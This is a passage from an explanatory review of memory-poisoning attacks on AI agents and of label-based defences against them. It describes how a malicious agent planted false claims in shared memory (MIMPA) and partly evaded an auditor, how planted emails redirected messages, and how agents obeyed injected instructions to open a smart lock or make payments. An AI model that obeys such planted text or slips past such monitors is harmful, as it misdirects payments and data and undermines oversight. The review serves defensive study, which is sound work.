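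Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how the programs handle memory. HERMES has a looser policy on what to keep, and it starts compaction at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is present whatever the user asks. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

HERMES's looser policy matters most when the malicious text contains no instruction. HERMES stored 64.50% of the plausible falsehoods, while OpenClaw stored 8.33%. The same policy is supposed to make HERMES better at long tasks, because it remembers more of what it learns. A company that tightens the policy to keep out false refund rules will probably keep out some true ones too.

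These figures come from a single model, and the email, Slack and web attacks were somewhat artificial. The benchmark put the malicious text straight into the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. It also marked the text as external data and told the agent to treat it as untrusted, which, if anything, should have made the attacks less successful.

### Do prompt-injection filters catch these attacks?

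Dash and colleagues tested four filters, already available to companies, that look for prompt injection in an agent's input. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge, best balanced catching attacks with letting harmless inputs through. It caught 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless inputs. DataFilter flagged 23% of the attacks and 53.33% of the harmless inputs.

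Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance. If one ticket in 1,000 contains an attack, PromptArmor would flag about 15 harmless tickets for every attack it caught.

Training the filters on memory attacks made little difference. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 38.33% to 47.67%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 0.33% to 5.33%. PromptArmor became slightly worse.

The filters miss many of these attacks because they check for signs of an instruction, which many of the attacks don't contain. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of the attacks that had recognisable signs but only 42.50% of those that didn't. A false refund rule can be worded exactly like a true one, so a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish them. It would need access to the company's actual rules, or at least a record of who wrote the text.

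### One malicious agent in a team of three

The attacker in MPBench is an outsider. In Ahn and Chang's experiment, it is one of the agents that share the memory.

The agents solve multiple-choice questions by debate. The system first searches the shared memory and gives all three agents the records it finds. Each agent answers independently, reads the other two answers and answers again. The team's answer is the majority's choice in the second round.

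The malicious agent sees the same retrieved records as its teammates and can influence the system only through what it contributes to the discussion. It can't write to the memory, edit records or control the search. It knows in advance which question to target and which wrong answer to steer the team toward, but it doesn't know the right answer.

The attack, which Ahn and Chang call MIMPA, works in three stages:

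1. The malicious agent chooses up to three of the ten questions that come before the target question, picking the ones that resemble it most. It tries to answer these correctly but adds a false claim about the target topic to its response. It limits the claim to that topic so that the claim won't affect the current answer.
2. The team answers correctly, so the system stores the discussion as a success, with the false claim in it.
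3. When the target question comes up, the search returns the stored discussion. The malicious agent points out that the claim applies to this question and urges the others to use it.

The memory in effect treats everything in the discussion as correct because the team's final answer was correct. But the answer didn't depend on the false claim, so getting it right is no evidence that the claim is true.

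Ahn and Chang took 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests reasoning in many subjects, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA uses questions from medical entrance exams. They compared two memory designs. The basic memory stores the full discussion of every question the team gets right and returns the three most similar discussions. G-Memory, an existing system, also stores failures and extracts general lessons from them. It returns one successful discussion and three lessons. Most of the tests used gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model.

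The success rate counts only questions that the team answers correctly without an attack. It is the share of these for which the team switches to the attacker's chosen answer. With the basic memory, the team normally got 67 of the 100 MedMCQA questions right. The memory stored at least one poisoned discussion for 98.5% of them, the search then returned one in every case, and the team chose the attacker's answer in 80.3% of those cases:

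*0.985 × 1.000 × 0.803 = 0.791*

The attack got past the storage stage for 66 of the 67 questions and past retrieval for all 66. The team gave the attacker's answer to 53 of the 67, a success rate of 79.1%.

Ahn and Chang also tested parts of the attack separately. In one version, the malicious agent planted nothing and made the same claim directly while the team discussed the target question. In another, it planted the claim, but a harmless agent replaced it for the target question. The table shows the success rates with gpt-5.4-nano before and after an auditing agent reviewed the discussions.

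| Memory and benchmark | Direct claim only | Poisoned record only | Full attack | Full attack after auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% | 15.7% |
| Basic, TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% | 45.8% |
| Basic, MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% | 67.2% |
| G-Memory, MMLU-Pro | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| G-Memory, TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% | 17.7% |
| G-Memory, MedMCQA | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% | 27.6% |

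On MedMCQA with the basic memory, the direct claim changed 8 answers and the full attack changed 53. The poisoned record changed 33 answers even when no malicious agent took part in discussing the target question.

Agents could follow a false claim from shared memory even when they knew facts that contradicted it. One question was about drugs that make the womb contract and a patient with heart disease. An agent rejected the malicious agent's claim when it was made directly, and correctly named the drug to avoid. But when the claim came from shared memory, an agent acknowledged the problem with that drug, yet followed the stored guidance and chose the other drug as its answer.

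Narrow claims worked better than general ones. With the MedMCQA questions and the basic memory, a bare claim in the stored record succeeded for 55.2% of the questions. Describing the situation the claim applied to raised the success rate to 62.7%, and restricting the claim to exactly that situation raised the rate to 79.1%. The agents seem to have accepted the claim as an exception to what they knew, though they would have disputed it as a general rule.

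The results with Google's Gemma4-31B were more extreme. Direct claims succeeded on at most 7.6% of questions, but the full attack succeeded on 87.8% to 92.6% with the basic memory. Gemma was better than gpt-5.4-nano at rejecting false claims from a teammate but worse at rejecting them from memory. Ahn and Chang also measured the probability that Gemma's harmless agents assigned to the attacker's answer. A poisoned record raised it to 0.61 before they saw any response from the malicious agent, whose urging then raised it to 0.86. The probability was only 0.03 after a direct claim without a poisoned record.

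Storing a claim in memory doesn't always make it more persuasive than stating it directly. On TruthfulQA with G-Memory, a direct claim worked better than a poisoned record alone, partly because G-Memory's search returned a poisoned discussion for only about half of the target questions. The attack was also less successful on MMLU-Pro with gpt-5.4-nano, probably because the agents could work out the answer again and see that the claim was wrong.

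### Would MIMPA work in a larger memory?

Some of the experiment's conditions made the attack easier. The attacker knew the target question beforehand, and the memory contained at most ten discussions when that question came up. Even if the malicious agent had picked its three planting questions at random, it would often have hit one of the three that the search ranked as most similar to the target question. With C(n, 3) for the number of ways to choose three items from n, the probability is:

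*1 − C(7, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120 ≈ 71%*

With 1,000 earlier questions, the same calculation gives about 0.9%. A real attacker would do better than chance by choosing questions on the right topic, as the malicious agent did in the experiment. But the attacker's records would also compete with many genuine ones on that topic.

The prompt may also have contributed. It described the retrieved records as past work that the team had kept because of a verified success. In the basic memory, the system had verified each final answer against the answer key. The agents might have been more suspicious if the prompt had said that nobody had checked the rest of the discussion. Most real tasks don't have an answer key, so a real team would have less reason to call its records verified.

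### Could an auditor have caught the attack?

Ahn and Chang's auditing agent used gpt-5.4-mini, a larger model than the audited agents used. For each target question, it read the discussions of the three planting questions and the target question, without knowing whether the attack had worked. It gave each discussion a suspicion score from 0 to 100. If any of the four scored above 50, the attack counted as a failure.

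On MedMCQA with the basic memory, the auditor reduced the attack success rate from 79.1% (53 of 67 questions) to 67.2% (45 questions). It flagged 15 of the 67 attempts, but seven of those had failed anyway. It flagged a discussion in which the malicious agent planted a false claim in only 3% of the attempts. An auditor would need specialist knowledge to notice that one medical claim in such a discussion was false. On MMLU-Pro, where the auditor could check the malicious agent's reasoning, it about halved the success rate.

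These figures assume that someone acts on a warning before the team uses its answer, since the auditor reviewed the discussions only after they ended and didn't remove anything from memory. Ahn and Chang ran the auditor only on attacked teams, so the results don't show how often it would accuse an honest agent.

### What happens to an entry over many sessions?

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through much longer periods of work. They added one malicious instruction to a tool's output during an agent's first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks for up to 35 sessions in one area, such as banking or travel. After each session, a memory system processed the record of what had happened, and before the next one it retrieved whatever seemed relevant.

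The study compared five memory systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. To see what a more determined attacker could achieve, another model repeatedly revised the malicious text based on how it performed in a separate test environment. The table shows the results for work within one area, and its first four columns of figures are for the original, unrevised text.

| Memory system | Runs in which the system stored the text | Later tasks for which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Runs in which the agent obeyed at least once | The same, with revised text |
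|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Four of the systems almost always stored the text in some form. Mem0 did so less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and loses some detail. Graphiti stored nearly everything but retrieved the text less often than any other system. In one inspected run, it had kept an exact copy of the malicious text, but its search returns relations between people and things, and those it returned didn't include the instruction.

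When the original text was retrieved, the agent obeyed it only about a quarter of the time, and even less often with Mem0. Revising the text helped most at this stage. With Letta, the agent obeyed after 64.1% of retrievals, up from 23.6%, although Letta retrieved the revised text only slightly more often.

Planted text can also multiply. When an agent obeys the planted instruction, its memory system records what it did, and that record may repeat the instruction. These later records appeared in about 40% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals with the original text and about 63% with the revised text. If the company found and deleted a planted refund rule, the operations agent might keep following it because it had stored several examples of itself doing so.

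A fuller memory weakens the attack. In another test, the agents worked in several areas, and their memories already contained about 50 sessions of harmless conversation when the malicious text arrived, so it had to compete with other entries for retrieval. Agents using Letta never obeyed the text in later tasks. Agents using Memora obeyed it in only 5.3% of later tasks, but they did so at least once in 45.2% of runs, and once may be enough if the task is paying a refund.

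### From one email to another agent

Two early attacks that poison an agent's memory, AgentPoison and MINJA, assume an attacker who can change the memory directly or interact with the agent, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026). The paper's own attack, GhostWriter, requires only that the attacker send the user an email.

In one example, an attacker's email claims that a colleague of the user has a new address. The user's agent processes the email automatically and stores the address. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the agent sends the message to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four language models, about 98% of the planted messages got into memory, and the average activation rate was about 60%.

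The false address is difficult for the same reason as the changed bank account in a refund request. People do change their email addresses, and an agent that refused to remember new ones would be less useful. The user also never sees a suspicious instruction, because their own request to send the email is ordinary.

When several agents share a memory, one agent may act on an email that another agent read. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou et al., 2026) describes how a poisoned entry can start in one agent's private memory and stay there unused for several rounds. The system then promotes it to shared memory, where an agent that the attacker never targeted retrieves it. The two agents may never exchange a message, so a monitor that checks only messages would miss the connection.

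### How well do current models resist injected instructions?

Current models ignore many injected instructions when they first see them. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the original malicious instruction during the first session in only 21% to 25% of runs, depending on the memory system.

An agent that resists malicious text in the first session may still obey it later. With Mem0, revising the text reduced its first-session success rate from 21.0% to 9.7%, but the share of runs in which the agent obeyed at least once in a later session rose from 14.5% to 39.8%. With Graphiti, first-session success fell from 23.1% to 4.3%, while the later figure rose from 24.7% to 30.1%. A benchmark that ended after one session, as the best-known prompt-injection benchmarks do, would have rated the revised attacks as weaker.

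The texts that the researchers revised against GPT-5.6-Luna also worked on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. These three models are small and fast, so the strongest models might resist better. A-MEM and Memora were consistently among the most affected memory systems, and Graphiti was the least affected with every model.

In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of twelve frontier models in three agent programs. Their agents used real tools on test inboxes, web pages and accounts, and some tests began with an already contaminated memory. The researchers scored whether an agent avoided harm separately from whether it recognised the attack. Agents that avoided harm often hadn't recognised anything wrong, and recognition was particularly poor when the attack came through stored state, a compromised add-on or a long chain of steps.

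Recognising an attack matters more in a shared memory than in a single conversation. Suppose the support agent reads a malicious ticket and does nothing harmful, but only because it has no access to payments. A test of outcomes alone would count this as a success. But if the agent hasn't recognised the attack, it may copy the malicious text into its note, and the operations agent, which does have access to payments, could then act on it.

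### Has this happened in real products?

Security researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on commercial products, and at least one form of the attack is in actual use.

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and ask for help. AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated what it calls a second-order prompt injection against them. In a second-order attack, an attacker gets malicious text stored, and the text takes effect when another process reads it. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes how an agent with few privileges could recruit one with more. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attacker could use the more privileged agent to copy sensitive data, change records or gain further privileges.

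The company's two agents are arranged in much the same way. The support agent can't make payments, but that doesn't protect the company if the support agent can ask the operations agent to make them. ServiceNow's protection features didn't prevent the attack, and AppOmni's Aaron Costello said the agents were behaving as "defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni recommends that companies supervise their agents and keep those with different duties apart. It also sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

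Dash and colleagues also mention memory poisoning in Google's Gemini, which Johann Rehberger reported in 2025, and in Amazon Bedrock, which Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported the same year. They call these real-world incidents, but they don't attribute any losses to them, and both reports came from security researchers.

The clearest evidence of actual use comes from Microsoft (2026), whose researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts written to plant promotional entries in the assistants' memories. The prompts came from 31 ordinary businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Some of them could have done this with free software advertised as a way to get AI assistants to cite a website more often.

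The attack starts with a button on a business's web page that offers to summarise the page. Clicking it opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to store the business as a source to favour in future conversations. If the assistant complies, the stored entry may influence its recommendations weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button.

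Microsoft's count shows that companies are attempting this, but not how often it works. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Microsoft doesn't say how many users clicked the buttons or how many users' assistants stored the entries.

A successful entry could also benefit people other than the business that planted it. Many of the websites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there.

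The attack also gets around any rule that bases trust on the channel through which text arrives, because the prompt reaches the assistant through the box where the user normally types. An assistant that gives user input a high integrity level and web pages a low one would treat the company's text as the user's request, and the resulting entry would look like a preference the user had chosen.

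## Can labels stop low-trust memory from steering a high-trust AI agent?

Labels can stop an untrusted entry from triggering a payment or supplying the account number for one, even if the model that reads the entry treats it as true. This works only if every source has the right label and every sensitive tool checks it. Labels also block legitimate work. In one test, an agent completed 53% of its tasks without label checks and 29% with them.

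### Tainting the whole context

The simplest design applies Biba's low-water-mark policy to the agent's entire context. Once the operations agent opens the refund note, its context is untrusted. The *harness*, the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, then blocks any call that would make a payment.

The design is sound because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Once the agent reads the note, it can't make payments, so the note can't influence one. The same restriction applies whether the note contains an obvious command or a false refund rule with no suspicious wording, which prompt-injection filters often miss.

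But the agent soon stops being useful. It can't pay an honest refund request, or even a different refund that finance has entered in its own records, because the note is still in the context. Restarting the agent doesn't fully solve this, because anything it saved after reading the note is also untrusted. HERMES copies its stored memory into every session, so under this design a single untrusted entry would block it from sensitive tools until someone deleted the entry and everything derived from it.

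### Handles and quarantined readers

*AgentKernel* labels each entry separately, which solves the problem with finance's refund because the harness can load only trusted entries for that task and leave the note in the store. But if a refund request exists only in the note, something has to read the note.

The harness can give the *planner*, the model that chooses the tool calls, a handle such as "note 42" instead of the note's text. The planner can then send the note to finance for review without reading it.

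If the planner's next step depends on what kind of note it is, the planner can call a quarantined reader, a second model with no tools. The reader processes the note and returns either another handle, such as "the amount in note 42", or one of a few permitted answers, such as "refund", "complaint" or "other". An instruction in the note may corrupt the reader's output, but the reader can't act on the instruction, so the worst result is a wrong answer. With *k* permitted answers, the note's influence on the planner is at most log₂(*k*) bits per read.

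The FIDES system (Costa et al., 2025) combines this separation with labels. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), FIDES keeps a confidentiality label and an integrity label for the planner's context. These labels reflect everything the planner has seen, so a note that the planner knows only by its handle doesn't taint the context. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the context's labels and the labels of the call's arguments.

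Low-trust memory still taints the arguments of a tool call that refers to it. Suppose an outsider wrote note 42, and the planner asks to pay "the amount in note 42" to "the account in note 42". The payment tool will pay the outsider unless it requires trusted arguments, in which case it will reject the call.

FIDES has an option that lets answers chosen from a small set pass its checks because they can carry little information. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that nobody looking at a particular run can tell whether such an answer was a harmless exception or a real leak. They add that the option was off in FIDES's own evaluation.

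### CaMeL and plans fixed in advance

In FIDES, the planner chooses one step, sees what comes back and chooses the next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the planner write the whole program before anything untrusted arrives. The planner sees only the user's request. If an employee asks for the refund in the newest note, the program might be:

1. Fetch the newest note.
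2. Have the quarantined reader extract the customer number, the amount and the account.
3. Check that the customer has paid at least that amount.
4. Pay the amount to the account.

An order in the note to delete the ledger would have no effect, because no step deletes anything. But the note still supplies the account in step 4. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and permitted recipients, and each tool has its own policy about which labels it accepts.

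Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated an attack that changes a value the agent reads from a message. A homeowner asked a CaMeL agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The agent's plan was correct, but an attacker had added text to the message that substituted the attacker's ID for the daughter's, so the agent gave the attacker access. A policy requiring the ID to come from a trusted source would block this attack, but it would also refuse the daughter's real ID, which came in the same message.

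A fixed plan also suits some jobs better than others. The steps for "Pay the refund in the newest note" are predictable, but the steps for "Deal with whatever is in the newest note" depend on text that the planner isn't allowed to see. The planner could write a program with a branch for every kind of note, but the note's content would then determine which branch runs. In one of the tests by Garby and colleagues, a CaMeL agent without policy checks had to follow the instructions in a file. Its planner wrote a loop that could carry out any tool call requested in the file, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's tool calls, which planning in advance is supposed to prevent.

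### Labels that last from one session to the next

An agent's memory lasts from one day to the next, but its plan and context do not. Girrens and Wang built SPA to keep the planner separate from untrusted data across a series of requests. In their example, an agent fetches an invoice on Monday and pays "the invoice we discussed yesterday" on Tuesday. The planner needs a record that the invoice exists, but showing it the invoice's text would let an attacker who planted instructions there influence Tuesday's plan.

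SPA solves this by storing each result in three parts: the value, its label and a short description. The planner wrote the description when it made the plan that produced the result, so the description contains no text from the invoice. On later days, the planner sees only the descriptions. To reuse a result, it adds a "retrieve" step to its plan, which returns the value with its original label.

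Before running a plan, SPA checks every step against the labels. Output from a tool or the quarantined reader is no more trusted than its least trusted input, so summarising an untrusted ticket doesn't make it trusted. SPA also tracks implicit flow, so a step such as "if the note mentions fraud, freeze the account" counts as untrusted if the note is untrusted, even though none of the step's arguments came from the note. If a tool call fails the check, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't let the planner keep revising it until it passes. If only part of a message to the user fails, SPA removes that part and shows the rest.

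These rules are stricter than they look. Suppose the company changes step 4 so that it pays the account on file instead of the one in the note. The account comes from a trusted customer record, but the plan found that record using a customer number from the note, so the account is also untrusted under SPA's rule. This makes sense, because the note's writer chose whose account the agent would look up, but it means that hardly any refund that begins with a ticket can reach the payment tool.

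*ClawMMU*, a design that has not been implemented, checks each argument of a tool call separately. Someone reviews each tool beforehand and marks which arguments need a trusted source and which can come from anywhere. For a payment, the account would need a trusted source, but the text of the payment reference might not. The harness traces each value to its origin and gives any value it can't trace the lowest trust level, so it would refuse a payment if it couldn't trace the account, rather than risk theft.

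The design doesn't restrict the model's decision to use a tool. A false note could still lead the operations agent to refund a customer who isn't owed anything, as long as the account number comes from a trusted source. An attacker who is also a customer could benefit from this, since the refund would go to their own account on file.

By default, *ClawMMU* gives all tool outputs the lowest level, apparently including an account number that the agent fetched from the company's own database. The *owner*, the person the agent works for, would have to approve that number. The owner can also approve a recurring action in advance, such as paying the monthly rent, but that approval doesn't count if anything untrusted is in the context when the model proposes the action.

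The design also deals with memories that turn out to be false. Each item has a counter that goes up when the owner revokes the item, and a derived entry records the counters of everything it came from. Suppose a summary records the refund note's counter as 0. When the company discovers the fraud and revokes the note, the counter goes up to 1. The next time an agent retrieves the summary, the harness stops relying on the summary's label, so nobody has to find every copy first. This addresses a problem Yang and colleagues observed, in which an agent's own records of obeying a planted instruction helped the instruction persist.

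### Labels on agents, tools and databases

SPA and ClawMMU label individual values. SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built, labels whole agents, tools and databases, and records which of them have passed information to which. Its policies then forbid certain paths. One of them is, in plain words:

*If an unverified agent passes information, directly or through others, to a tool that isn't low in sensitivity, block the tool call.*

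In the SEAgent case study, a user installs an outside developer's web-search agent, which has hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy and allowed to open the door, but SEAgent blocks the call because the path to the lock began with an unverified agent. Checking only the lock agent's permissions would have let the call through.

The company would have trouble choosing its labels. SEAgent labels an agent by whether someone has verified it. The support agent would presumably count as trusted because the company built it, even though the danger comes from the tickets it reads. The company could label the note store as an unverified database, and another policy would then stop the store's contents from leading to a payment. But finance's notes in the same store would get the same label.

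SEAgent can also ask the user what to do, and one option is "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception for the path the information took. If an employee chose it for a legitimate refund, the exception might also let through the next false note, which would take the same path from the support agent through the store to the payment tool.

SEAgent clears each agent's context between requests. It keeps past requests and tool results in a separate record with their origins, and a model picks out the ones that matter for the next request. SEAgent then restores the paths that led to them, so old text from a web page is still identified as coming from there. However, each agent has its own record, which protects agents from one another's memories but doesn't give them a shared memory.

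### What has anyone proved?

Costa and colleagues proved noninterference for FIDES's agent loop, whatever tools it uses. Garby and colleagues point out that FIDES's guarantee for secrets doesn't cover cases where a secret determines what the agent does next. They also found several gaps in the tracking of CaMeL, which has no comparable proof. For example, an untrusted value became trusted when it was inserted into a longer piece of text. Another gap arises when a secret determines whether the program changes a variable. CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the change happens, but an unchanged variable can also reveal the secret.

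LLMbda is a minimal programming language for agents. Its programs can prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label. The proofs of its properties are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The theorems cover the interpreter that actually runs the agents.

Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference compares the outputs of two runs, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the theorem for LLMbda compares probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability of a trusted outcome x when the store contains one untrusted note, and Q(x) its probability with a different untrusted note. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run may never finish or a label check may stop it. The theorem states that, for any two such notes:

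*There is an R, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, with P(x) ≤ R(x) and Q(x) ≤ R(x) for every x.*

Suppose a program has two trusted outcomes:

| | Send the case to finance | Refuse it | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first note (P) | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| With the second note (Q) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| A possible R | 70% | 30% | 0% |

These figures satisfy the theorem. The program behaves as if it always had a 70% chance of sending the case to finance and a 30% chance of refusing it, and the two notes only change which runs fail. If the second note instead led to 60% and 40%, R would have to add up to at least 110%, which the theorem rules out. Garby and colleagues also show that the total difference between P and Q (half the sum of the differences for each outcome) is at most the average of the two chances of getting no result. Here both are 15%. If a program always finishes,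 the note can't affect its trusted outcomes.

The theorem holds however easily the model is manipulated, but it assumes that the developer has labeled each source correctly and put a check in front of each sensitive action. If a search tool returned every note as trusted, the theorem would still hold and the false refund would still go through. LLMbda also treats all data sources as part of the program, which isn't true of a real payment service or a database that other people change.

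Getting the first label right can be hard. SPA treats the user's request as trusted, so when an employee pastes a customer's ticket into a request, the ticket gets the employee's integrity level. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label them. Data without a label should count as untrusted.

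LLMbda also lets a program endorse data. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, but a program that endorses the refund note gives up its protection against that note.

### How much useful work do labels block?

Most available figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, chat, travel and banking tools while attackers hide instructions in the tools' outputs. Girrens and Wang ran SPA on all 97 AgentDojo tasks and on a version that splits each task into two to five requests, so that later requests depend on stored results. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL and Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda, on the 16 banking tasks. The table gives attack success as a percentage or as a count of completed runs.

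| System | Model | Tasks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, no label checks | gpt-5.4-nano | all | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| SPA, label checks | gpt-5.4-nano | all | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, no label checks | gpt-5.4-nano | all, split | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| SPA, label checks | gpt-5.4-nano | all, split | 0.2% | 35.3% |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | GPT-5.2 | banking | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
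| CaMeL, policy checks | GPT-5.2 | banking | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| Randori, endorsement allowed | GPT-5.2 | banking | 2 of 432 | 75.0% |
| Randori, endorsement allowed | Qwen3.7-plus | banking | 0 of 432 | 75.0% |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | banking | 0 of 432 | 62.5% |

In SPA and CaMeL, the checks prevented few successful attacks, because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all of them, and reduced each system's useful work by more than 20 percentage points. On the unsplit tasks, SPA's checks prevented four successful attacks in 949 attempts, all on one banking task that requires the agent to act on a file's contents. SPA rejected about 53% of runs because of their labels, usually when a plan passed a tool's output to a more sensitive tool.

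The labels are still worth having, because a plan fixed in advance doesn't stop every attack. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never include, so a fixed plan defeats those attacks by itself. The refund note is different, because the plan already includes a payment and the attacker only has to change where it goes. A benchmark with more attacks of this kind would leave more for the labels to stop.

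Both of Randori's failures were of this kind. The task was to read a file and make the payment requested in it, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false request. Randori's planner had endorsed the file's contents before reading them. With endorsement switched off, Randori blocks the attack but also can't do the task when the file is genuine. Garby and colleagues consider such cases beyond what information-flow control can solve, since the only remaining difference between the genuine file and the false one is their content.

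The banking results are imprecise because there are only 16 tasks. CaMeL's 37.5% has a margin of error of nearly 27 percentage points either way, and some of the attacked CaMeL runs didn't finish. CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That figure covers all four sets of tasks and a different model, so it doesn't contradict the banking result. The banking tasks are probably more relevant to a company that wants an agent to make payments.

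SEAgent seems to avoid the trade-off between security and usefulness, though Ji and colleagues measured the two on different tasks. On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero. They measured usefulness on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tool-use tasks, where an agent with SEAgent's memory got 68.3% of tool calls right, compared with 73.0% for an unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, its score fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

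In a related test without the memory, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent used Wikipedia, which was labelled as an unverified source, before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues write that a real deployment could avoid this by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would unblock the tasks, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let strangers influence what the agent writes in a health record.

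There is even less evidence about systems with several agents. SEAgent's defence of the smart lock is a single case study. Its larger test, with teams of agents on travel and mortgage tasks, ran without policy enforcement because the tools were simulated. It shows that teams can still work with the memory design, but not how often enforcing the policies would stop them.

### What if the attacker knows the defence?

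AgentDojo's attacks predate these defences, but an attacker who knows how a defence works can design an attack against it. Narisetty and colleagues note that researchers did this to twelve defences that rely on training or filtering the model. Most of the twelve had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the new ones.

In June 2026, they tried something similar on Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent doesn't use labels, but it too enforces its rules outside the model. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent and ran it on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo sets.

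| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, attack designed for it | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent uses a language model to update its permissions, and the new attack tried to get that model to treat the harmful action as routine. The attack succeeded slightly less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack's weakness may explain its low success rate as much as Progent's defence does. They work for LaunchSafe, which develops this type of security tool, and describe the results as preliminary.

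They found no independent test of this kind that covered CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems in the same way. An attacker would have little reason to write persuasive text to get past a label check, since the check doesn't depend on what the text says. The attacker would do better to look for a source with the wrong label, a tool without a check, or an employee who approves requests without reading them.

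Girrens and Wang designed SPA to stop delayed attacks but tested it mainly against immediate ones. In one version, they let the planner see stored values, which SPA is meant to prevent, and attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They concluded that the attack was a weak test of stored text. Yang and colleagues' revised attacks would be a better test, because they often did nothing in the first session and worked later.

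Tasks that change as the agent works are another difficulty. Narisetty and colleagues report that retests of CaMeL and Progent on AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, showed problems with assigning policies and with defences that block too much. Girrens and Wang regard some loss as unavoidable if untrusted data may never drive a trusted action. They suggest labelling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument, and endorsing data after an explicit check. Randori's results support the last suggestion, since allowing endorsement raised its completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus from 62.5% to 75.0%.

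### Does permission to read an entry let it steer the reader?

A shared memory also needs rules about who may see, change or delete an entry, which help against some attacks. If only finance can change finance's notes, the support agent can't overwrite "refund refused" with "refund approved". But the refund note breaks none of these rules. The support agent is allowed to write it, the operations agent is allowed to read it, and nobody has tampered with it.

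*MAP-Graph* is designed to keep a complete record of owners, readers and sources, but such a record can't limit the note's influence on a payment unless the payment tool checks it.

*ClawMMU* treats the two permissions separately. It normally separates memories by owner and purpose, but an owner can issue a token that lets a model read two sets together. The token doesn't raise the trust level of any memory in either set. The company could use one to let the operations agent read the support agent's notes, but the operations agent would still need someone's approval to pay an account number it found there.

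## How can an entry in AI agents' memory earn higher trust?

An entry can earn higher trust because of what it says, where it came from or who has confirmed it. Checks on its content are the easiest to fool because the attacker writes it. Its origin is harder to fake, but knowing that the refund note came from a public ticket gives the company no reason to trust it more. For the note to earn higher trust, someone has to confirm it, and the company then relies on whoever confirms it.

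### Trust scores

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1. An agent's score rises when its writes are consistent and falls when they contradict other entries, contain flagged content or arrive in sudden bursts. An agent whose score drops below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. Each entry records its writer's score at the time of writing.

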